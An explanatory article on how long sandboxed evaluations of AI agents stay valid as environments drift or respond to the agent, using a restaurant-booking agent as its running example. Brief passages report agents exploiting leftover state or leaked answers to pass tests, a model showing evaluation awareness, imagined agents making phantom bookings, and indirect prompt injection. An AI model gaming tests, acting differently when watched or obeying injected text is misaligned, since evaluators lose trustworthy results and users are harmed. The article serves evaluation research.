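# Validity of sandboxed AI evaluations when deployment environments change over time

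## What does a sandboxed evaluation hold fixed?

A sandboxed evaluation tests an AI system in a closed copy or simulation of the setting where the system will work. Evaluators can reset the copy, so every run begins with the same files, web pages and records. Developers and government institutes use such tests to judge what a system can do and whether it is safe to release. The system may then stay in use for months or years while the software, people and rules around it change. How far the result still applies depends first on what the copy held fixed.

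### The agent and its surroundings

The core of a current AI system is a model, usually a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text or images and produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. To do something like reserve a restaurant table, the model also needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model and harness together form an agent, which works through a task over many steps and reacts to what it finds. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

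An agent's deployment environment is everything outside the agent that affects its results in use. Evaluators have some choice about where to draw the line between the two. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a fair comparison of models requires the same prompts, memory and tools for each, while a comparison of finished agents can let these differ because they are part of the product. Someone who relies on an agent for a year relies on the finished product, so for questions about lasting use, the agent includes both the model and its harness of prompts, memory and tools, and the environment is everything outside them.

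Researchers have tested agents that book restaurant tables on both a live website and a frozen replica of it. Given a request such as a table for four on Friday at half past seven, the agent has to find the restaurant, look for the slot, fill in the user's details and confirm. *Agent Q* (2024) used the live site of OpenTable, a reservation service. A booking there took 13.9 steps on average, and if the requested time was gone, the agent might have to settle for the nearest one. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built a frozen replica of the same site, called OpenDining, along with replicas of ten other popular sites. A table that is free in OpenDining is free again at the start of every later run.

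### Why every run starts from the same state

Evaluators use sandboxes partly for safety. An agent on a live booking site can spend real money and reserve real tables, so a thousand test runs would leave restaurants holding a thousand tables for no one. Sandboxes also make tests repeatable. Garg and colleagues consider reproducible evaluation nearly impossible on real websites, whose data and layout change constantly. Repeatability in turn allows fair comparison. If one agent is tested on a live site in March and another in September, a gap between their scores may come from changes to the site. *WebArena* (2023) therefore runs its benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on standalone websites, free of unpredictable edits and of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. A replica also lets evaluators create difficult conditions on demand, such as a slow connection or an error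 halfway through a booking, which nobody outside the company can arrange on a live site.

Resetting the environment mostly means copying machines. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on desktop computers, phones and the web. It restores a clean snapshot of a virtual machine on Linux, clones a baseline machine on macOS, and clones a simulated phone on iOS. Then it loads the task's data and arranges the applications that the agent will see.

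Failing to reset the environment between runs spoils results in ways that are easy to miss. Agents create files, install packages and store intermediate results, and *AlphaDiana* (2026) warns that later tasks may inherit this hidden state, making scores depend on task order. In some internal tests, Anthropic found its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark that left the correct answers in GPU memory, where agents could read them. The paper's checklist recommends clearing old state before each task, freezing the environment on release, and avoiding external websites that keep changing. By the criteria in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a test on live instances of a business platform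 does not count as sandboxed, because evaluators cannot reset it deterministically. Keeping the environment fixed is therefore recommended practice in the field.

### What stands still and what is missing

A sandboxed evaluation holds files and tools fixed. The booking agent gets one version of a browser, one calendar application and one payment form. Researchers often build these tools themselves. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications, including a travel-booking service, a food-delivery service and a bank, partly because the commercial originals need real accounts and payments or are too unstable. These applications support 180 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. The imitation bank's transfer form changes only when its makers change it, whereas a real bank can change its form without its users' control.

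In OpenDining and related test websites, Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, availability, on-screen messages, dates and time zones. They also logged the agent in beforehand and removed the CAPTCHAs. An agent that does well on OpenDining has shown that it can find and reserve a table, but the test doesn't cover what happens when its session expires or the site flags it as a bot.

In the simplest tests, the user is a single written request. More elaborate tests simulate a person. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone agents for card services, each simulated caller has a fixed persona, a private goal and a manner of speaking. The caller can respond to the agent but has no history with it. By contrast, someone who has used a restaurant booking agent for six months may have learned to type "the usual, Friday" and expect a table.

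Sandboxed evaluations usually leave out other AI systems, including other copies of the agent under test. *VAmoS Bench* runs 100 simulated calls, each with its own database. If restaurant bookings were tested this way, all 100 runs could book the same table at 7:30, whereas in a real city only one would get it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined failure that would not occur in a test of a single agent. On a Friday in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and restaurants' own AI systems overbook in response. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people cannot dine, even though each system performs flawlessly by its own objective.

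Attackers are also missing unless the test is about security. In deployment, a dishonest restaurant could hide text in its listing that instructs visiting agents to choose the most expensive menu, which is called indirect prompt injection. Security tests do include an attacker, but often a fixed one that doesn't adapt when an attack fails. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes cyber ranges in which analysts set the attacker's access in advance and can replay the same attack.

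Sandboxed evaluations also hold organisations and their rules fixed, including cancellation terms, the reservation site's conditions of use and consumer law. Evaluators write some of these rules into the task and leave out the rest. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working at a simulated airline desk, found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the task as written, although its solution served the customer better. That loophole is open again on the next run of the sandbox, but a real airline would probably close it if it noticed customers using it.

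### From a score to a claim about next year

Suppose the booking agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in OpenDining (an invented figure). A company that wants to offer the agent to customers will tend to read more into the number than that, in stages:

1. The agent completed 90% of these tasks in this sandbox.
2. The agent would complete about 90% of the bookings that customers ask for today.
3. The agent will still complete about 90% of them a year from now.

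The first statement is the record of an experiment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare such a record to a wind-tunnel measurement. Engineers can interpret the measurement because they controlled the airflow, but it guarantees nothing under conditions they did not test.

Inferring the second statement from the first requires two kinds of validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that psychologists who study testing apply the word "validity" to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test itself, so one test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what the evaluators claim it measures. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found a crude failure of construct validity in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks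 because some requests were deliberately impossible and doing nothing counted as correct. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "external validity" to mean the degree to which a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those in the test. Here, that requires OpenDining to behave enough like the live site and the 100 tasks to resemble what customers want.

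If the replica matches the live site today, the second statement can be sound even if the site's owners replace the whole booking page tomorrow. The third statement would not be sound in that case, because it needs temporal validity, which Munger (2019) defines in *Knowledge Decays* as external validity when the target setting lies in the future. Temporal validity rests on the fixed-environment assumption, which is that the deployment environment stays close enough to the tested one for the result to still apply.

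A more faithful replica doesn't show how the agent will perform after the live site changes, and neither does a trial on the live site, which only shows how the agent performs there this month. Singh and colleagues arrange evaluation in stages, from offline benchmarks through simulation to a supervised field trial and then continuous monitoring. Only the monitoring stage relaxes the assumption of a fixed deployment distribution, meaning a fixed mix of situations that the system encounters. They also distinguish repeatability from transfer to the target setting. If the booking agent scores 90% in OpenDining every month for a year, the evaluators learn that neither the agent nor OpenDining has changed much, but they learn nothing about the live site.

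A replica shows a site as it was when the builders copied it, which may be some time before the test. An evaluator who runs an unmodified 2025 replica late in 2026 therefore assumes the site has been stable for a year, even before making any claim about the future.

Social scientists disagree about how far researchers can rely on an assumption of this kind. Munger argues that where the objects of study change quickly, as they do online, "knowledge decay" may be a large source of error. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply to a later version of his argument, summarises it as the claim that an analyst who refuses to make strong assumptions generally cannot produce findings that extend to the future. The reply says his conclusions may be too pessimistic about research practice. Much depends on which assumptions about change are reasonable, and for the booking agent it seems possible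 to judge this separately for each part of the task. The steps for confirming a table for four may well be different next year, even though the request will mean the same thing.

### Outside change and induced change

Outside change, which the technical literature calls exogenous, would have happened without the agent. For example, the reservation site redesigns its search page, a restaurant closes, or a legislature passes a consumer law. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists the deployment of competing systems and shifts in regulation among the changes that AI systems encounter. Induced change, or endogenous change, is caused by the agent's own use. If thousands of people let the agent book for them and cancel more casually than they would by telephone, restaurants may begin to ask for deposits, which adds a payment step that no test included.

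Trivedi and colleagues argue that mainstream AI research makes three assumptions, mostly without stating them: that the environment does not depend on what the system does, that it stays the same from training to deployment, and that other agents need only be predicted, not treated as players who respond. Outside change breaks the second assumption and can leave the other two intact. Induced change, which they call endogenous non-stationarity, breaks all three. It occurs when people, institutions or algorithms adapt to a deployed system, changing how its surroundings react or the signals that stand in for its goal. For the booking agent, this means that diners cancel more freely, restaurants demand deposits, and rival agents learn to grab tables earlier.

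The same event can be either outside or induced change. A deposit rule is outside change if restaurants would have adopted it anyway, for example after a bad year for no-shows that had nothing to do with AI. A rival's new agent is outside change for the first company, but the disruption it causes is induced change for the rival. The amount of induced change also depends on scale. A hundred users will hardly change how a city's restaurants operate, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that reactions to weakly capable systems may be small.

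Before release, an evaluator can compare the live site with the replica and note what has changed, but cannot observe the reaction to the agent. That reaction does not exist until people use the agent widely, so it is not in any past data.

### When the system itself changes

A result can also fail to carry over even if the environment doesn't change. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. In one test of GPT-5.5, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 52% of samples, though the model still answered correctly.

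More often, somebody changes the harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves relevant context as a run gets longer. A harness that saves its state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. A company that gives its booking agent a new harness six months after the test is therefore offering a different, possibly better, system under the same model name.

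Weights could also change. Developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and users get that frozen version until the next update. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. A model might learn that people who push back against a refusal usually have honest reasons, and gradually refuse less, without anyone having attacked it. When the piece appeared in January 2026, the leading models were not yet learning this way at scale. This kind of learning differs from memory, where the system looks up stored notes and the weights stay the same. The distinction is less sharp for an agent, because memory is part of its harness. A booking agent with a year of notes about its user differs from the agent that evaluators tested, which had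 no notes.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. That is reasonable when the question is whether a model knows how to write malware, because the answer depends little on the model's surroundings. It is less safe when the question is whether the model will refuse to write it, because attackers keep looking for new ways to ask. It is wrong for the booking agent, which can fail a year later with identical weights because the site now requires a deposit. A developer knows when it has shipped an update and can run the tests again, but it isn't notified when restaurants change their terms.

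## When does a result from a fixed environment still hold later?

If the booking agent stays exactly as the evaluators tested it and faces only outside change, the test result holds until the environment has changed enough to invalidate it. (Induced change follows different rules.) The result may hold for years if the agent barely depends on the parts that change, or for a day if it depends on them heavily.

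### A bound on the period of validity

Suppose the company can tolerate failure in 5% of bookings and the agent fails in 2% of them in the sandbox. The safety margin, m, is the difference between the two, 3 percentage points.

Outside change uses up this margin at a speed that depends on two further quantities. One is sensitivity, s, the number of points by which the failure rate can change for each unit of distance between the current environment and the tested one. The other is the drift rate, v, the distance that the environment moves in a month. At a distance d from the tested environment, the failure rate can differ from the measured one by at most s × d. After t months, d is at most v × t. Therefore:

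change in failure rate ≤ s × v × t

The result supports the company's claim for as long as this change is no larger than the margin, so:

period of validity ≥ m ÷ (s × v)

The company could measure the distance between the tested site and the current one by counting how many interfaces (the pages, forms and buttons the agent uses) have changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that each 1% of interfaces that change adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, and that 2% of interfaces change each month. The failure rate then rises by at most one point a month, so a margin of 3 points lasts at least three months.

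This is an elementary bound, not a published law of AI evaluation. It combines the definition of a Lipschitz function, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, with the fact that distance is at most speed times time. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization*, a political science preprint, derives closely related limits on how uncertain a measured causal effect becomes as time passes. It measures distance by the Wasserstein divergence, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one statistical distribution into another.

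The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The measure of distance registers every change that affects the agent. A count of interfaces would miss a new cancellation policy on an unchanged page.
- The sensitivity and the drift rate are ceilings. Averages are not enough.
- The sandbox matched the live site at the start, and 2% was the agent's true failure rate there.
- The agent doesn't change, and its use doesn't affect the drift.

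If all of this is true, the agent will stay under 5% for at least three months. It could stay under 5% for a year, because some changes will make no difference and others will make booking easier.

The three months begin when the builders copy the site. If building the sandbox, running the test and approving the release take six weeks, about half of the guaranteed period has gone before the first customer books a table. Munger makes a similar comparison in more recent work on experiments. According to Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*, one of Munger's criteria for whether an experiment should give the same result when repeated is how quickly researchers can experiment relative to how quickly what they study changes.

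### How sampling error shortens the period

The evaluators can only estimate the true failure rate from a limited number of runs. If the agent fails 2 of 100 tasks, its true rate could easily be 4%, and even an agent with a true rate of 6% would fail 2 or fewer about one time in eighteen. A cautious evaluator therefore measures the margin from the upper limit of a confidence interval. The table below uses a one-sided 95% limit, treats the runs as independent and keeps the other figures from the example.

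| Tasks run | Failures | Upper limit on true failure rate | Margin below 5% | Guaranteed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | none | none |
| 500 | 10 | 3.4% | 1.6 points | 1.6 months |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 2.1 points | 2.1 months |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 2.8 points | 2.8 months |

So a test of 100 tasks, a common size for an agent benchmark, can't support the claim even on the first day.

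Sensitivity is also an estimate. To measure it, the evaluators might build a second copy of the site with 10% of its interfaces altered and run 1,000 tasks on each copy. If failures rise from 2% to 7%, the best estimate of sensitivity is 0.5 percentage points for each 1% of interfaces changed. But the sampling error on that 5-point rise is about 1.8 points either way, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. At the cautious end of both estimates, with a failure rate of 2.9% and a sensitivity of 0.68, the result would hold for about a month and a half.

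### When speed does not matter

The bound depends on the drift rate only through its product with sensitivity. If a result has zero sensitivity to some part of the environment, that part can change every hour without shortening the period over which the result holds. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* gives an everyday example, in which people assume they know what flicking a light switch does because the mechanism stays the same in ordinary use. Repainting the room would not change what the switch does.

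A booking agent might likewise be unaffected by page design if it books through a programming interface, a channel that a site offers to other software. An evaluator can test this by running the agent on copies of the site with many different layouts. If the failure rate stays about the same, the evaluator has some reason to think that later redesigns won't change it, at least if they are like the ones in the test.

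Most agents depend on many parts at once, so the bound is the sum of the products for each part. For example, 20% of page layouts might change every month, with each 1% adding only 0.01 points of failure, while login and payment steps change at 1% a month, with each 1% adding 2 points. Layouts would then add 0.2 points of failure a month, and login and payment steps would add 2, ten times as much, although they change at a twentieth of the speed. Someone who watched only the layouts would expect a margin of 3 points to last fifteen months, but it could be gone in six weeks when both parts are counted.

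### Fast parts, slow parts and the length of use

A test can't reproduce every change in the environment, so evaluators need a principle for deciding which changes to leave out. A useful one comes from economics and systems theory. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

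Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains the result with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 15 and 25 degrees and the next has cubicles at 25 and 35. Several hours later, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 30. Several days later, the whole building is at 25.

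During the first hours, each room settles almost independently of the other. Over the following days the rooms affect each other, but only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track them. Simon's general result is that each group behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. The approximation is good when the links between groups are weak. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out its accuracy as a function of the strongest coupling between groups and of properties of the groups themselves.

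Ando and Simon's result applies to software tests only by analogy, but it suggests comparing how fast each part of the environment changes with how long someone relies on the evaluation result. This comparison gives three cases.

A result from a fixed environment still holds if the environment changes little while the agent is in use. A company that needs the agent for a two-week food festival can treat the site as constant. At 2% a month, about 1% of the interfaces will change during the festival, which adds at most half a percentage point to the failure rate.

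Some parts of the environment change quickly but follow a stable pattern, and for these the right measure is the agent's average performance. The load on the site's servers rises and falls all day, and the company doesn't care about any particular minute. Suppose the site is busy 20% of the time, and the agent fails 1% of bookings when the site is quiet and 6% when it is busy. Over a month the agent fails 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2% of bookings. A test on a frozen copy of the site would give 1% if the copy came from a quiet moment and 6% if it came from a busy one. The evaluators have to sample both conditions in their real proportions. They can't use a single copy at average load instead, because the failures may occur only at the peaks. The average is the wrong measure where a single bad hour would be intolerable.

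When the environment and the agent change at similar speeds, the test has to include changes in both. Suppose the site issues a new booking form every 28 days, and the agent's harness stores instructions for the form and refreshes them at the same interval. If the refresh comes one day after each new form, the instructions are out of date for one day in 28. If it comes one day before, they are out of date for 27 days in 28. The same agent on the same site could therefore work nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the timing. A frozen copy cannot show this, because its form always matches the instructions or never does. Averaging over many forms does not help unless the test also reproduces the order and timing of the changes.

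Evaluators may not often be able to separate fast and slow parts this cleanly. Simon calls near-decomposability a rather strong property and says that very few of all conceivable systems have it, though he thinks it is common in nature and in organisations. He gives consumption as an exception within the economy, because it has strong links to most other parts, while most prices depend closely on only a few others. Shared services could be linked as widely in the environments where software agents work. If thousands of sites use the same login provider, a change by that provider affects all of them at once, and an evaluator who assumed the sites would change independently would be badly wrong.

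### Thresholds and sudden shocks

An accurate estimate of slow average drift can still be misleading. The site's pages might take two seconds to load at the time of the test and a little longer each month. If the harness times out after ten seconds, the slowdown doesn't affect the agent's score until load times exceed that limit, and then nearly every booking fails. A year of steady scores before then would be no evidence that the agent was safe from the drift.

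Thresholds can make the guaranteed period very short because the bound depends on the steepest sensitivity anywhere along the way. Suppose the site has 100 interfaces, and every booking passes through one of them, a login page. If the agent can't use a new version of that page, changing 1% of the interfaces raises the failure rate from 2% to 100%. The sensitivity is then 98 points for each 1% changed, and the guaranteed period falls from three months to about eleven hours. The evaluators could weight each interface by the share of bookings that pass through it, so that a new login page counts as a large change. This gives a more reasonable sensitivity, but the measured change in the environment then happens in jumps.

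Jumps are a problem in their own right. A site that redesigns 24% of its interfaces at once, about once a year, has the same average drift as a site that changes 2% every month. On the first site, nothing happens to the agent for most of the year, and then its failure rate can rise by 12 points overnight. If such redesigns arrive at random, the chance of one within three months is about 22%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company could rely on the test for only about 19 days. Statements about a site with jumps therefore have to take the form of a probability, where steady drift allowed a guarantee. (A redesign of that size is at least easy to notice.)

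### The same investment in different years

Economists have measured how much a sound result from one year can differ from the results of other years. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) used data that followed the same people over time to study the returns farmers and others earn on investments.

Rosenzweig and Udry used three years of data from 1,352 households in 75 communities in northern Ghana. An earlier experiment had randomly given some of these farmers cash or rainfall insurance, which led them to invest more in clearing land, preparing fields and fertiliser. This allowed Rosenzweig and Udry to estimate the return on an extra dollar of such investment. In one group of communities, which they call typical, the estimated return was 54% in one year, −192% in another and +248% in the third. A study covering only one of those years would have found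 either a large gain or a large loss.

Sampling error accounts for about half of the variance in the yearly estimates. One standard correction for it shrinks the three figures to 32%, −112% and +146%, but the swings are still very large. Returns also varied more from year to year within a group of communities than average returns varied between groups.

Rainfall explains some of the variation. To find out how misleading one year's results can be, Rosenzweig and Udry combined the sensitivity of returns to rain with long weather records, 65 years for Ghana and 26 for a village in India. Their formula resembles the bound above. An estimate from one year is within a chosen distance of the long-run expected return only if that year's rainfall differed from the average by less than that distance divided by the sensitivity. For a distance of 10 percentage points, they put the probability at a little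 more than 1% in India and 2% in Ghana. These figures assume no sampling error, so a larger survey in the same year would not have helped. They are also upper limits, because other shocks, such as changes in crop prices, add to the variation. Rosenzweig and Udry prove that leaving out a source of variation makes a single estimate look more dependable than it is, unless the missing source is perfectly correlated with an included one.

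Farming in dry regions is about as exposed to its surroundings as any human activity, so we should not expect a booking agent's failure rate to vary as much as a harvest. Rosenzweig and Udry found milder versions of the pattern elsewhere. Among small non-farm businesses in Sri Lanka, an experiment run only in the dry season would have put the return on capital about 25% lower, on average, than one run in another season. In Indonesia, Esther Duflo had used earnings from 1995 to estimate the return to schooling at 7%. Returns there rise with the price of oil, which happened to be close to its decade average in 1995. Rosenzweig and Udry calculated that data from 2000, when oil was expensive, would have made the estimate about 1.5 percentage points too high.

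Testing an agent on many sites in one month may not substitute for testing it on one site over many months. Rosenzweig and Udry tried a similar substitution in Ghana. They used differences in rainfall between communities in a single year to predict returns in later years, given the rain that fell in those years. The correlations between predicted and actual returns were −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Communities with more rain also differ in other ways, such as wealth, so comparing them mixes the effect of rain with the effects of those other differences. Similarly, the sites with the newest designs may also belong to the richest companies, and an agent could do well on them because they load faster.

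### Conditions that no past data contain

Next year's rainfall will probably be within the range of the last 65 years, but Munger is concerned with changes that have no such record. The standard methods for applying a finding from one place to another require that every relevant combination of conditions in the new place also occurred in the old one. Munger argues that this requirement can't be met when applying findings to the future, because the set of conditions keeps growing. His example is censorship in the Middle East before the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s. Governments had long secured favourable media coverage by censoring, but this stopped working once enough people had camera phones and internet access. Earlier studies could not have adjusted for smartphone ownership, because it did not yet vary.

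Large amounts of past evidence help predict whether a result will hold, but they don't guarantee it. Munger describes work by Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii on how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. With census data from more than 50 combinations of country and year, their models could generally predict the effect in other countries and years without bias. But a strictly enforced two-child policy would eliminate the effect in any country that adopted one, whatever the earlier data showed.

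Munger's objection is to the bound's measure of distance. An evaluator can list the interfaces that exist today and count how many have changed, but the list will not include kinds of interface that nobody has invented yet, such as a credential that sites might one day demand from software agents. Testing on the present site cannot show how sensitive the result is to that credential.

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* presents the later version of Munger's argument as a contradiction: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the target, but the target of a prediction is in the future, which nobody can know. The reply is that ordinary experiments also depend on unproved assumptions. For example, researchers usually analyse a randomised trial by assuming that treating one person does not affect another person's outcome. On this view, a researcher who refuses to make any assumptions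 can't measure an effect in the present either.

The reply seems right that uncertainty about the future is no reason to give up on prediction, and Munger's position is less absolute than the contradiction suggests. He accepts that some knowledge carries over to new conditions because they resemble old ones, and he says that other errors matter more for most questions in social science. He makes an exception for online behaviour, and booking agents work online. For them, a period of validity calculated from known kinds of change needs a further allowance for unknown kinds, whose size is a matter of judgement.

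### What one snapshot can establish

A single test records how the agent performed in one state of the site, but it can also show what the agent is capable of. If the agent once found a way to charge a customer twice, a later redesign of the site gives the developer little reason to disregard that capability.

The ranking of two agents can reverse as their environment changes. Suppose agent A fails 2% of bookings and agent B fails 4%, but each 1% of interfaces that change adds 0.5 percentage points to A's failure rate and only 0.1 to B's. After 5% of the interfaces have changed, which takes two and a half months at the earlier drift rate, both agents fail 4.5% of bookings. From then on, B fails less often, even though A was better when tested.

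Evaluators can measure both agents' sensitivity by building several altered copies of the environment and testing the agents on them all in the same week. One frozen copy isn't enough, because nothing in it varies. Measuring the drift rate requires observations from at least two dates, but they need not involve the agent. Rosenzweig and Udry had only three years of farm data from Ghana, but they could use 65 years of rainfall records that a weather station had kept for other reasons. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested an agent only once could use old versions of websites and dated lists of software changes to estimate the drift rate.

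## What changes when the environment responds to the system?

The booking agent's three-month guarantee was based on the assumption that using the agent would not affect the drift. That assumption fails once restaurants and rival agents react to it. The environment then depends partly on how the agent behaves, so a test in the old environment measures the agent under conditions that its release will change.

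### Predictions that change what they predict

The most developed theory of such reactions covers predictive models, which are simpler than agents because they only issue forecasts or scores. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

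Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of examples that appears once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on that distribution:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A test before release measures the average loss of model θ on D(φ), the distribution of data collected while some system φ was in use, rather than on the data that would result from deploying θ. Similarly, a replica of a booking site reflects how restaurants treated whoever was booking tables before the agent was deployed.

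When the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is stable if, on the data produced by its own deployment, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, a signal indicates which side is more likely. To add numbers to their example, suppose that side comes up 70% of the time when nobody makes predictions, and that a model giving it a probability of 50% + θ raises the real probability to 70% + θ/5. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

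| Model | Predicted chance | Real chance once deployed | Error on old data | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The test on old data ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The optimal model also exaggerates, giving a probability of 83% to something that happens 77% of the time. It still has the lowest error because its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering and contrast it with learning. A platform steers its customers when it pushes them towards consumption that better suits its objectives, rather than learning what they like.

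Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate never contradict them. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the result is better. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because current data generally don't show how another model would perform after its own release.

### When retraining settles down

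Developers often deal with changing data by retraining on the most recent examples, which works well in the coin example. The model predicts 70%, and the real chance becomes 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, and the real chance becomes 74.8%. With further retraining the predictions approach 75%, and each round shrinks the remaining gap to a fifth of its previous size.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

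ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the furthest the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model's parameters. Its original name is sensitivity, but "responsiveness" is clearer here because the earlier bound used sensitivity for the environment's effect on the result, while ε describes the system's effect on the environment. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as a model departs from the best one. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. People must therefore react weakly enough to each new version that retraining still brings the model closer to the stable one.

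Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a similar everyday case. After a concert, a navigation system recommends a small road that looks fastest, many drivers take it, and the road soon becomes congested. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants' response was weak and diverged when it was strong.

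More recent work removes the limit on responsiveness but no longer guarantees a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such a model may not exist, and that even where one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. They prove that a developer can still reach stability, however people respond, by choosing at random among the successive versions that a suitable learning algorithm produces. In the alternating case, the versions would cluster just above and just below one half. This result is reassuring for anyone who fears runaway feedback, but it doesn't help an evaluator much, since a system can be stable at a level of error that did not show up in any test before release.

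A company that never retrains its booking agent has nothing to converge. In the basic theory the environment moves once, from D(φ) to D(θ), and stays there. Combining the definition of responsiveness with the sensitivity s from the earlier bound gives

change in failure rate ≤ s × ε × distance between θ and φ

The bound now depends on how much the new system differs from the one the environment had already adjusted to, and no longer on time. A result for a minor update to a widely used agent may therefore carry over well, but the first agent of its kind has no predecessor to compare it with.

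### Slow responses and outside change

Restaurants will take time to adjust to a new agent. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) accounts for such delays by letting the next distribution, d′, depend on the current distribution, d, as well as on the model, θ: d′ = Tr(d; θ), where Tr is a fixed transition rule. In one version, some groups respond to the latest model while others still respond to older ones because news reaches them late. In another, the population closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its full response in every period.

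When the population responds to a model with a delay, the condition for retraining to converge tightens from ε < γ/β to ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β. If β and γ are equal, ε must be below one half instead of below 1. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each change of model is 2ε times as large as the one before, so at ε = 0.6 the changes grow by 20% every round. In their simulation of loan applications, models also cycled periodically when the response was strong, but only with the delay. One remedy is to wait until the population has settled before retraining.

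If the system stays frozen, a delay in the environment's response mainly affects what an early measurement can establish. If restaurants make about 15% of their remaining adjustment each month, data from the end of the first month reflect 15% of the eventual adjustment, and data from the end of the first year reflect 86%.

Meanwhile the world also changes for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put outside and induced change into one formula:

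D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

At time t, a share α_t of the data comes from a distribution P_t, which the model does not affect, and the rest responds to the model. Feedback is easier to control when α_t is larger. If α_t is always at least half, for example, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong in the rest of the data. But P_t may drift, and the stable model then changes too. The guarantee for retraining weakens as the total distance the stable model moves increases.

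Lee and Zrnic used credit data to simulate a population in which some applicants adjusted whatever features they could to improve their scores and others did not respond to the model. When the unresponsive group's characteristics changed at random each round, retraining did better if that group's share shrank quickly. When those characteristics stayed fixed, retraining did better if the share stayed large. So customers who ignore the system make a test result more durable only if their characteristics are not changing for other reasons.

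### From predictions to agents

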